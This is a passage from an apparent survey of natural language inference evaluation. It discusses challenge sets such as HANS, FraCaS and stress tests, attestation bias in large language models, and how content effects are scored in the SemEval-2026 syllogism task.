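The same models scored between 67% and 89% on MultiNLI, but at least 98% on the new items in its style. The new items may be easier. They also exclude every pair whose intended label a volunteer rejected, whereas MultiNLI includes many pairs on which its annotators disagreed. Disputed labels may therefore account for more of current models' recorded errors on MultiNLI than missing or misleading cues do.

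## Test sets that target one phenomenon at a time

Many of the weaknesses of SNLI and MultiNLI arose because crowdworkers chose which inference each pair would test. Researchers who want to keep NLI as a diagnostic tool can make that choice themselves and hold the rest of the pair constant. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this with pairs such as these:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
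|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor | The actor paid the judge | entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge | The actor paid the judge | not entailment |

The hypotheses are identical, so a hypothesis-only model would give both pairs the same answer and get one wrong. The premises contain the same words, so counting shared words doesn't help. Background knowledge doesn't help either, since a judge could as plausibly pay an actor as an actor could pay a judge. To get both pairs right, a model has to use word order and the passive "was paid by". If it gets only the second pair wrong, its developers would have a much better idea of where to look than they would after a wrong answer on MultiNLI.

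### FraCaS and PETE

The FraCaS test set came out of a European project that ran from 1993 to 1996. In *Using the Framework*, Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996) presented it as a way to test the inferences of any language system or theory of meaning. It has about 350 items in nine classes: quantifiers such as "every", plurals, anaphora (pronouns and similar expressions), ellipsis, adjectives, comparatives, time, verbs, and attitudes such as belief. Most items have one or more premises and a question, which the system answers with "yes", "no" or "don't know".

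Bos's example from FraCaS, about Europeans' freedom to travel, can be worked through in first-order logic. With ∀x for "for every x" and → for "if ... then", its premises are:

1. ∀x (european(x) → right(x)): every European has the right to live in Europe.
2. ∀x ((person(x) ∧ right(x)) → free(x)): every person with this right can travel freely within Europe.
3. ∀x (european(x) → person(x)): every European is a person.

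Every European has the right to live in Europe (premise 1) and is a person (premise 3), so by premise 2 every European can travel freely within Europe. The answer to "Can every European travel freely within Europe?" is therefore yes. If we change "every European" in premise 1 to "some Europeans", the argument covers only those Europeans, and the strict answer becomes "don't know". A system that answers yes to both versions either misreads the quantifier or ignores the premises and relies on what it has learned about travel in Europe.

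Cooper and colleagues wrote that researchers would need "a deeper understanding of lexical issues" even to tell which inferences in the suite depend on sentence structure and which on particular words. The suite is also small, with about 39 items per class on average. If a system gets 80% of 39 items right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points in either direction. Two systems' scores on comparatives, for example, would have to differ greatly to be good evidence that one system handles them better.

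In *SemEval-2010 Task 12*, Yuret, Han and Turgut (2010) limited their test, PETE (Parser Evaluation using Textual Entailments), to syntax. PETE compares parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. From "The man with the hat was tired", a system should infer that the man was tired but not that the hat was.

To find items, Yuret and colleagues ran several parsers on difficult sentences and looked for disagreements that affected the meaning. They turned each disagreement into a short hypothesis about two related words, adding "somebody" or "something" where the grammar required it. For example, "John kissed Mary" becomes "John kissed somebody". They kept a hypothesis only if at least three untrained workers judged it and all agreed, so disputed labels should be much rarer than in MultiNLI. About half the hypotheses met this standard, leaving 367. The best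 of 20 competing systems scored 72.4% on the 301 test items, and always answering yes scored 51.8%.

PETE showed differences between parsers that the usual measure had hidden. The MST parser found 92.0% of the grammatical links in a standard test and the Berkeley parser found 91.2%, but on PETE they scored 59.8% and 68.1%. However, a parser can't answer yes or no by itself, so to get these scores the organisers wrote a second program that compares the structures of the two sentences. A competing team's four systems named after the Berkeley parser scored only 48% to 54%. The team may have configured the parser differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the comparison step. A system can therefore parse both sentences correctly and still give the wrong answer, even when the inference needs only syntax. It can also answer correctly without parsing, for instance by rejecting "The hat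 was tired" because hats don't get tired.

### Test sets for neural models

When neural networks began to score well on SNLI, several teams built targeted sets to see what the scores meant. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by changing the premise, usually by a single word. For example, "A little girl is very sad" entails "A little girl is very unhappy". Every replacement word appeared in SNLI's training data, so no model could fail because a word was new to it. Workers checked the resulting 8,193 pairs, which people found easier than SNLI (an estimated 94.1% correct, against 87.7%).

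Models scored much lower on these examples. ESIM, a leading model of the time, fell from 87.9% on SNLI to 65.6%, and two others fell by 24 and 33 points. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour substitutions right but only 21.0% of the ordinals ("fifth" for "16th") and 3.3% of the planets. Its accuracy depended heavily on how often the same two words had been paired in contradictions in the SNLI training data. It scored 40.2% on pairs that never appeared there and 98.5% on pairs that appeared at least 100 times.

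The overall score can be misleading because 7,164 of the pairs (87%) are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every system Glockner and colleagues tested, including a simple one that looked up the two words in WordNet and scored 85.8%. They recognised this bias and recommended the set only as a supplement to SNLI's own test.

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from observed errors. They read 100 MultiNLI pairs that a strong model had got wrong, grouped them by apparent cause, and wrote programs to generate a "stress test" for each of six causes. The last column gives the same model's accuracy:

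| Test | Share of the 100 errors | What the program does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | | | 74.2% |
| Word overlap | 29% | adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| Negation | 13% | adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| Antonyms | 5% | replaces a word with its opposite | 15.1% |
| Numbers | 4% | changes a quantity or adds "more than" or "less than" | 21.2% |
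| Length mismatch | 3% | adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48.2% |
| Spelling | 3% (all bad grammar or spelling) | misspells a word in the hypothesis | 51.1% |

The remaining errors have no stress test. They include the 12% that required world knowledge, which Naik and colleagues left out because such pairs are hard to generate automatically, and the 26% for which they found no obvious cause.

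The name of a stress test may not describe why a model fails it. The negation test adds a phrase containing "not" because models had learned to associate that word with contradiction. This association should have led models to answer "contradiction" wrongly more often, but their wrong "neutral" answers increased instead. Naik and colleagues concluded that the negation had mattered less than the extra words, which made the two sentences look less alike.

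McCoy and colleagues tested for specific shortcuts in a set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A model using one of these shortcuts answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a certain relation to the premise:

| Shortcut | The hypothesis is | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor"; "The doctor paid the actor" |
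| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced"; "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran"; "The artist slept" |

A program generated the 30,000 pairs in HANS from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, nearly always answered "entailment", so they got almost all of the first half right but in most cases less than 10% of the second. BERT answered "entailment" every time the subject and object had changed places, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Linguists unfamiliar with the test scored 97%. Crowdworkers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

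Training on MultiNLI did little to discourage these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right label and 261 where it gives the wrong one. In about half of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could label those pairs correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation.

The Diverse NLI Collection, the recast set of more than half a million pairs, covers seven phenomena: whether an event happened, names, pronouns that differ in gender, sentiment, relations between people or things, puns, and inferences that depend on a verb and its grammar. It is large enough to train a neural network, which FraCaS is not. But as Poliak warns, automatic recasting can leave artifacts, like the ungrammatical hypotheses in the earlier recast set FN+. Errors are also harder to trace to a specific cause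 for some phenomena than for others. For example, a model may miss a pun because it doesn't know one of the word's meanings or because it doesn't see that the sentence uses both.

Poliak argued in 2020 that researchers should use such sets to find out which phenomena a system handles, but he did not propose abandoning general collections. He cited an older view that test suites and samples of ordinary text complement each other, and Naik and colleagues likewise wanted to supplement existing tests. Poliak complained that researchers had used the new sets almost entirely on models trained for NLI, when the same pairs could show what other systems, such as translation systems, had learned about meaning.

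### HANS scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use HANS, though often with older or smaller models. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a model from 2018, scores 84.6% on MultiNLI but 52.4% on HANS. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores 70.6% on HANS when given the task in a prompt. Llama got 98.9% of the entailed pairs right and 42.3% of the non-entailed pairs.

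On HANS, Llama answered "entailment" on 98.9% of the pairs where that was correct and on 57.7% of those where it wasn't, a difference of 41 points. Since the two halves of HANS are equal in size, this difference equals twice the accuracy minus 100, or about 5 points for BERT-base. BERT-base hardly distinguished the two kinds of pair, while Llama did distinguish them but was also strongly biased towards "entailment".

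A model can lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon being tested. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleting the nouns from MultiNLI made one commercially hosted model give its most frequent answer on 65% of items, up from 38%. The model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance as measured by ordinary accuracy, but 49% after a correction for this tendency. Llama might likewise do better on HANS just by answering "entailment" less often.

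Changing the training input can also reverse the tendency. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned in the ordinary way answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. When the models also received a graph of each sentence's meaning, they answered "not entailment" on about 87% of pairs. Half of the pairs are entailments, so neither kind of model could have scored above about 63%, and adding the graphs had mostly replaced one default answer with another.

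Methods that discourage shortcuts have had some success. The method in *UNMASK* raised BERT-base's score on non-entailed overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3% and lowered its MultiNLI score by about a point. None of these models is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how the newer models would do.

### Word knowledge or sentence meaning

In one pair from Glockner and colleagues, the premise is "The man is holding a saxophone", the hypothesis is "The man is holding an electric guitar", and the correct label is "contradiction". The pair is supposed to test whether a model knows that these are different instruments, but a model that knows this might still answer "neutral", because a man can hold both. Glockner and colleagues explain in a footnote that the label depends on an assumption taken from SNLI that the premise mentions the most prominent things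 in the scene, so a second instrument would have appeared in it.

A wrong answer could therefore come from a gap in word knowledge or from a different interpretation of the premise. A researcher could test the second possibility by changing the premise to "The only thing the man is holding is a saxophone". If the model then answers "contradiction", it probably distinguishes the two instruments and had allowed for a second one in its first answer. If it answers "entailment" both times, it may treat a saxophone as a kind of electric guitar, or it may be responding only to the words that the two sentences share.

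Glockner and colleagues got better evidence about word knowledge than any single pair could give by testing KIM, a version of ESIM with access to WordNet's relations between words. KIM scored 83.5% and ESIM scored 65.6%. The two models are otherwise similar, so missing word knowledge probably caused many of ESIM's errors. Glockner and colleagues went further and concluded that the test required only such knowledge.

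The results for planets don't fit this conclusion well. The simple WordNet program got all 60 planet pairs right, so the necessary relations were in WordNet, yet KIM got only 5% right. KIM may not have received those relations in a usable form, or it may have given more weight to the similarity of the sentences. In either case, adding the planets to WordNet would not help, because they are already there.

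### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may fail a targeted test because it can't learn the phenomenon or because its training data never required it to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which. They train a model on an ordinary dataset, train it a little more on examples from the challenge set, and then test it on new examples from both. They distinguish three outcomes:

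| Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises to near the original score | stays high | the original training data lacked such examples |
| stays low | stays high | the model has a deeper weakness |
| may rise or not | falls | the two datasets conflict, for instance because each has its own artifacts |

They tried this on five of the stress tests with ESIM and a simpler model. On word overlap and negation, 100 examples were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap, and its MultiNLI score stayed high. Performance on spelling errors and length mismatch improved little. A version of ESIM that also processed words letter by letter did no better on the misspellings, so the weakness was not just in how the model represented words.

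The numbers test produced the third outcome. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but became substantially worse at MultiNLI. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. About 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. A program with three rules of this kind scores over 80%. A model can therefore raise its score without any numerical reasoning, even though the low scores had looked like a failure of that ability.

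The first outcome has a similar problem, because a model may close the gap by learning to ignore the words that the test adds. Naik and colleagues had already seen this when they retrained a simple network on MultiNLI pairs with "and false is not true" attached. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, nearly its score on ordinary MultiNLI. When they attached "green is not red" instead, it scored 49.0%. The network had learned to disregard one phrase without learning that obvious truths in general add nothing to a sentence.

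Researchers can detect this kind of narrow learning by leaving some types of example out of the extra training. McCoy and colleagues retrained their models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS, and most then did very well on HANS. They also trained BERT with some templates withheld. It handled some new types well, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably", but got 0% on passives that entail the hypothesis. The extra training had included only passives that don't, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailment".

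The second outcome is also inconclusive, since a model that learns nothing from a few hundred examples might learn from many thousands. Liu and colleagues regard fine-tuning as only one way to inoculate a model. A researcher could instead put a few examples in the prompt of a current chat model, and would, for the same reason, need to test it on examples built differently.

### Whether the training data settles the answer

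A researcher can fault a model for failing to generalise only if its training data showed what the right generalisation was. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, began by removing the need for word knowledge. They generated sentences such as "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and made any two different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs logically unrelated. In this language, being a baker does not imply being a person, so to compare these words a model only has to detect whether they are the same. A theorem prover assigned the labels, so they were not open to dispute.

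This control let them describe an error more precisely than most results from ordinary NLI datasets allow. An LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, scored 95.6% overall but 26.9% on pairs that were neutral only because some of the words differed. It treated the sentence about the Swiss baker as entailing "Every wild baker sells some rock". The network had apparently retained "every", "some" and which positions were filled, but not the particular adjectives and verbs.

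Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) set out a condition for fair training data in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a simple learner that works through a sentence's structure from the bottom up and memorises what each operation does to each input. The training data is fair if this learner can master the whole task from it.

Their small example uses the values T (true) and F (false), the operator ¬, which reverses a value, the operator ε, which leaves it unchanged, and ⇒, which gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F. The learner also sees the intermediate results:

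| Training | Intermediate result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ T | T |

The test includes T ⇒ ¬T, which is not in the training data. The learner can work out the answer because it was trained on examples where ¬T is F and T ⇒ F is F. If we delete the third row, it has no examples of ¬ applied to T and no way to work out the result. A wrong answer would then not be evidence about its ability to generalise.

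Geiger and colleagues built a difficult dataset from their artificial sentences, but kept it fair by including sufficient training data. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, while two networks designed to compare the sentences phrase by phrase scored 80.2% and 90.3%. Because the task was fair, the researchers could attribute the failures to the networks' design. However, the training data included a label for every pair of matching phrases. Without those labels, the task was no longer fair, and every model failed.

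Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that the condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. People understand sentences whose exact structure they have never seen, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of models. In one experiment, small Transformers translated sentences into formulas. Phrases like "on the plate" described only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but described subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). The models got none of the test sentences right. Training still lacked the tested combination when the researchers added phrases like "painting the spaceship", but accuracy rose to 32% if these described both subjects and objects, compared with 0.2% if they described only subjects.

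Moisio and colleagues conclude that seeing a variety of phrases in the same roles helps a model infer that the phrases are interchangeable. Training data can therefore support a generalisation without strictly determining it, and the line between fair and unfair tests is less sharp than the 2019 definition suggests. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical pattern the test requires. This rules out unfamiliar verbs as an explanation for failure, though it doesn't guarantee that MultiNLI teaches the right inference.

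### What a matched pair leaves open

In the two pairs about the judge and the actor, only the roles in the premise change, so any difference in a model's answers must come from that change. The answers still don't show how the model interpreted either premise. Several ways of answering are possible:

| How the model answers | "The judge was paid by the actor" | "The actor was paid by the judge" |
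|---|---|---|
| Reads the passive correctly | entailment | not entailment |
| Says "entailment" if the words overlap | entailment | entailment |
| Takes the first person named as the payer | not entailment | entailment |
| Says "not entailment" after any passive premise | not entailment | not entailment |
| Says "entailment" if the hypothesis reverses the order of the names | entailment | not entailment |

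The approaches in the first and last rows both give the right answer every time, but the last does so without using who paid whom. Another pair would distinguish them, because "The judge was paid by the actor" does not entail "The actor was paid by the judge", even though the names are reversed. A model could also pass that test with a slightly more complex rule about "was" and "by", and researchers would need yet another pair to detect it.

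Wrong answers are just as ambiguous. A model that answers "entailment" to both original pairs may be counting words, or it may read both premises correctly but favour "entailment" so strongly that the difference between them doesn't change its answer. If it also had to translate the second premise into a formula, paid(judge, actor) would be evidence that it had understood who paid, and paid(actor, judge) would show a misreading.

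## Experiments that vary what a model already knows

McCoy and colleagues' sentences are about unnamed judges and actors, so background knowledge doesn't help with them. Most text, however, is about real people and places, and a large language model's training data includes a great deal about many of them. The model can fail because it lacks a fact that an inference needs, but it can also answer "entailed" because it already treats the hypothesis as true, whether or not the premise supports it.

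NIST's annotators could exclude pairs whose hypothesis followed from background knowledge alone, because they decided what that knowledge included. Nobody decides what a language model knows, and it may learn the hypothesis itself during pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. That knowledge is then another possible cause of a wrong answer, and the model may correctly answer "entailed" without using the premise.

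### Attestation bias and random premises

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for this mistake in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They used 1,784 pairs of short sentences from the Levy/Holt dataset. Both sentences in a pair mention the same two things, and entailment never runs in both directions. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse.

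To measure whether a model already treated a hypothesis as true, the researchers showed it the hypothesis without its premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They called the hypothesis attested if the model answered "true". This measures the model's answers, which may differ from what its training text contained.

The models answered "entailed" more often when the hypothesis was attested, but this might only be because true hypotheses follow from their premises more often. To test this, McKenna and colleagues replaced the relation in each premise with a random one that applies to the same types of entities. For example, they changed "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas" and kept the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis is still true but no longer follows from the premise, so a model that uses the premise should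 stop answering "entailed".

GPT-3.5 still wrongly answered "entailed" for 41.3% of attested hypotheses (those it judged true) and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the ratio stayed at 2.2.

McKenna and colleagues inspected the random premises and found that 9.6% did entail the hypothesis and another 3.8% were undecided. A broad hypothesis, such as one that something is found in a certain country, is probably more likely both to be true and to follow from a random premise by chance, which could account for part of the gap.

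A hypothesis-only model makes a similar mistake, but it learns its cues from a dataset's own training pairs. McKenna and colleagues did not train their models on Levy/Holt and gave them only four worked examples in the prompt. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias must have arisen in pretraining. Balancing the words in a dataset would not remove this bias, because what a model has learned about the world will affect its answers on a newly written dataset too.

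### Changing the names

The random-premise test compares hypotheses that a model believes with different hypotheses that it doesn't, and these may differ in other ways. McKenna and colleagues got closer to a causal test by keeping the relations in a pair and changing the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference works just as well for Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. The table gives recall, the percentage of true entailments that each model found:

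| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Types, such as "location X" and "food Y" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Other real names, rare in news text | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Other real names, common in news text | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

A model that used only the meaning of "exports tons of" would do equally well in every row. McKenna and colleagues concluded that the models use names to look up memorized statements, and that training on a lot of text about something makes it harder for a model to draw new inferences about it. The models may also have had enough information about Helsinki to treat apple exports as unlikely, but too little about the rarer places to do the same. Prior knowledge would be interfering in either case. Some of PaLM's drop with "location X" may reflect the odd wording, since it did better with rare names.

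Names matter most when belief and entailment point in different directions. McKenna and colleagues illustrate this with pairs about four companies:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Answer based on belief alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | entailed | entailed |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | not entailed | entailed |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | entailed | not entailed |
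| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | not entailed | not entailed |

They divided Levy/Holt into pairs where the model's prior belief gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. When names were replaced with entity types, the scores were 67.1 and 18.8. A single score for the whole dataset would have combined very good results with results close to chance.

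Hiding the names also made another shortcut more noticeable. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to say that a random premise entailed the hypothesis if the premise's relation was rarer in ordinary text than the hypothesis's. Guessing this way often works because specific words such as "sprint" are rarer than the general words they entail, such as "run", but it requires no understanding of either word.

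Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tried to use the bias instead of suppressing it. To decide whether "Lions are fed on hay" entails "Lions eat hay", their program asks a language model for other animals and foods that make the premise true, such as horses and hay. It then asks whether each new premise entails the matching hypothesis, and averages about ten answers. If the relation in the premise entails the one in the hypothesis, all the new hypotheses will be true, so a model that simply accepts true hypotheses will give the right answer.

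This raised the score of GPT-3.5 from 23.9 to 35.5 and that of Llama 3 70B from 36.7 to 50.9, while types alone made little difference. Where belief and label conflicted, GPT-3.5 rose from 0 to 10.0 and Llama 3 from 0 to 23.8. But where they agreed, GPT-3.5 fell from 82.0 to 56.1, so its gap between the two groups narrowed mostly because it did worse on the easy pairs. The higher overall scores don't show that either model had begun to use the premise, because the method could work even with a model that ignored the premise at the last step.

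### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

Syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, allow a cleaner separation of belief and inference. Everything a reader needs is in the premises, so there is no dispute about which outside facts are allowed. A content effect is a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable the conclusion is. To measure it, researchers cross validity with believability, as in these examples from Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*:

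| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. Therefore, Luna is an animal. | All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. Therefore, eagles can swim. |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. Therefore, some pets are dogs. | All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. Therefore, rocks are clouds. |

- Luna is one of the cats, and every cat is an animal, so Luna must be one too.
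- The eagle argument has the same form. Its first premise is false, but if all birds could swim, eagles could.
- The furry pets might all be rabbits. The conclusion about dogs is true in the real world, but the premises don't guarantee it.
- Rocks and clouds could both be soft and still be different things.

Someone who accepted every believable conclusion and rejected every other would be right about Luna and the rocks and wrong about the eagles and the pets. (Bald eagles can in fact swim, so the believability labels are not beyond dispute either.)

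People, too, are more willing to call an argument valid if they find its conclusion plausible. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), by Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, cites decades of psychological evidence for this, including a 1983 study of syllogisms by Evans and colleagues. It also cites a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that found the same tendency in language models, on syllogisms and on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing an "if ... then" rule.

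The causes may still differ between people and language models. Psychologists usually explain the human effect as a conflict between quick intuition and slower deliberation. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that language models' internal representations of validity and plausibility are closely aligned, and that the degree of alignment predicts the size of a model's content effect.

### SemEval-2026 Task 11

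SemEval, an annual series of shared tests for language systems, made content effects the subject of a 2026 competition. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training and set four subtasks:

| Subtask | Languages | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | judge validity |
| 2 | English | judge validity and pick the relevant premises from a longer list |
| 3 | twelve | judge validity |
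| 4 | twelve | judge validity and pick the relevant premises |

The twelve languages are English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

The ranking score combines accuracy with the content effect (CE), both on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

In subtasks 2 and 4, the average of accuracy and F1 for the chosen premises takes the place of accuracy. Shaikh and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with a content effect of zero on the first three subtasks, so their score there was 100. On the fourth, accuracy and F1 were both 89.06 and the content effect was 2.89:

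89.06 / (1 + ln 3.89) = 89.06 / 2.36 ≈ 37.8

Shaikh and colleagues' score of 37.8 placed them sixth, while the winning team scored 97.18. In their results table, they attribute the 37.8 to their English model from subtask 2, run on test items that ChatGPT had translated, but in the text they attribute it to a different set-up.

They trained fairly small networks on syllogisms generated by a program, from about 23,500 for the first subtask to nearly 650,000 for the fourth, and added a penalty for treating believable and unbelievable arguments differently. On subtask 1, networks trained without the penalty scored 100, so the wide coverage of possible forms in the generated data was apparently enough.

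The competition's content effect measures more than the influence of belief. It averages the accuracy gap between believable and unbelievable arguments of equal validity with the gap between valid and invalid arguments of equal believability. For a program that always answered "invalid", the first gap would be zero and the second would be 100 points. Its content effect would therefore be 50, even though its answers did not depend on the content.

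In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model extract the structure of each argument and a logic solver check it. The solver-only version correctly classified 97–98% of invalid arguments, but only 50.5% of the valid believable ones and 53.9% of the valid unbelievable ones. They report a content effect of 26.28, nearly all of which came from rejecting valid arguments of both kinds.

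The measure is also very noisy, as Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, point out. Subtask 1 had 191 test items, or about 48 for each combination of validity and believability. Chance alone will spread a few errors unevenly. For a model that is equally accurate on all four groups, with accuracy a (as a proportion) and N items in each, they estimate an average content effect of

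200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With a = 0.98 and N = 48, this gives about 2.3, which lowers the score from 98 to about 45. Only four entries in subtask 1 had a content effect clearly larger than an unbiased model would show. As a result, a more accurate team could rank below a less accurate one. One team made a single error (99.48% right) and scored 57.68, while another made four (97.91% right) and scored 95.81 because its errors were evenly spread.

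### Converting the argument before checking it

Several teams removed the content before judging validity. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had the language model Gemini 3 Flash replace the three terms of each argument with letters. The eagle argument would become "All A are B. All C are A. Therefore, all C are B." Each of the three sentences must have one of four forms ("all", "no", "some" or "some ... not"), and the terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible syllogisms, of which 24 are valid. A simple program then checks whether the argument is one of these 24, so beliefs about eagles can't affect this step.

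*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar lookup. Kartáč and colleagues instead had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into first-order logic, and passed the formulas to a theorem prover. Two other teams used abstract forms in training. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced real terms with placeholders and reached 96.34% accuracy on subtask 1. The small models in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) were trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation and scored only 27.80.

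| Subtask 1 | How it decides | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | trained network | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | letters, then lookup | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tested by Muhamad and colleagues | answers directly | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | formulas, then theorem prover | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

Gemini's score is less than half of the perfect scores, but this is not evidence that belief influenced it. An unbiased model with Gemini's accuracy would have a content effect of about 2.0 under Kartáč and colleagues' formula.

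The lookup is reliable only if the conversion before it is correct. Muhamad and colleagues illustrate their method with this argument: some housecats enjoy chasing mice, any animal that enjoys this is a feline, and therefore all cats are animals. With A for animals, B for felines and C for cats, they convert it to "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." This is a different argument, which concludes that all cats are felines. Both arguments are invalid, so the lookup still gives the right answer. The mistake is visible to anyone who reads the converted argument, but it would not show up in a score for validity.

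### Misread or overridden

If a model accepts more invalid arguments when their conclusions are believable, and the forms and wording are otherwise balanced, belief is affecting its answers. An ordinary NLI score can't establish that. But belief could affect the answers at different points. A model may answer "invalid" because it reads "All birds can swim" correctly and then rejects the conclusion because it seems false. It may also give that answer because it misreads the premise, perhaps as "Some birds can swim", since that is the usual claim in text about birds.

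Akinfaderin and Diallo's system shows that the second kind of error is possible, because the structure it extracts is open to inspection. One argument begins, "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass:

∀x (human(x) → glass(x))

The language model recorded it as a "no" sentence, which means that no humans are:

∀x (human(x) → ¬glass(x))

The solver then correctly found that the conclusion didn't follow from the structure it had received. In Akinfaderin and Diallo's full system, five language-model classifiers vote, and the solver decides only when the vote is three to two. The solver wrongly overruled the majority 11 times, each time by rejecting a valid argument, and eight of those arguments had unbelievable content. The researchers suggest that absurd premises may be harder to extract, but 11 cases are too few to be sure.

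Kartáč and colleagues report evidence for the other route, from 500 syllogisms on which they tried several versions of their system:

| What Qwen3 4B does | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the argument and answers | Qwen3 4B | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Translates it into formulas | theorem prover | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Translates it into formulas | Qwen3 4B | 79.2% | 20.2 |

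The prover did so well with the formulas that most of them must have been adequate. When Qwen judged the formulas itself, it was wrong about a fifth of the time, so most of those errors came after the translation. The formulas still contained words such as "flower" and "plant", which could have let belief interfere with its judgments. It is less certain that Qwen goes wrong at the same point when it answers directly, because it translated one sentence at a time and may process a whole argument differently.

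Some of the measured content effect may come from a model's difficulty with the language of the test items. Shaikh and colleagues tested one of their models on subtask 4 in the original languages and again after ChatGPT translated the items into English. Its content effect fell from 8.24 to 2.21 and its accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.1%. The arguments were as believable as before, so the model had probably misread some of the originals, unless the translation also simplified their wording.

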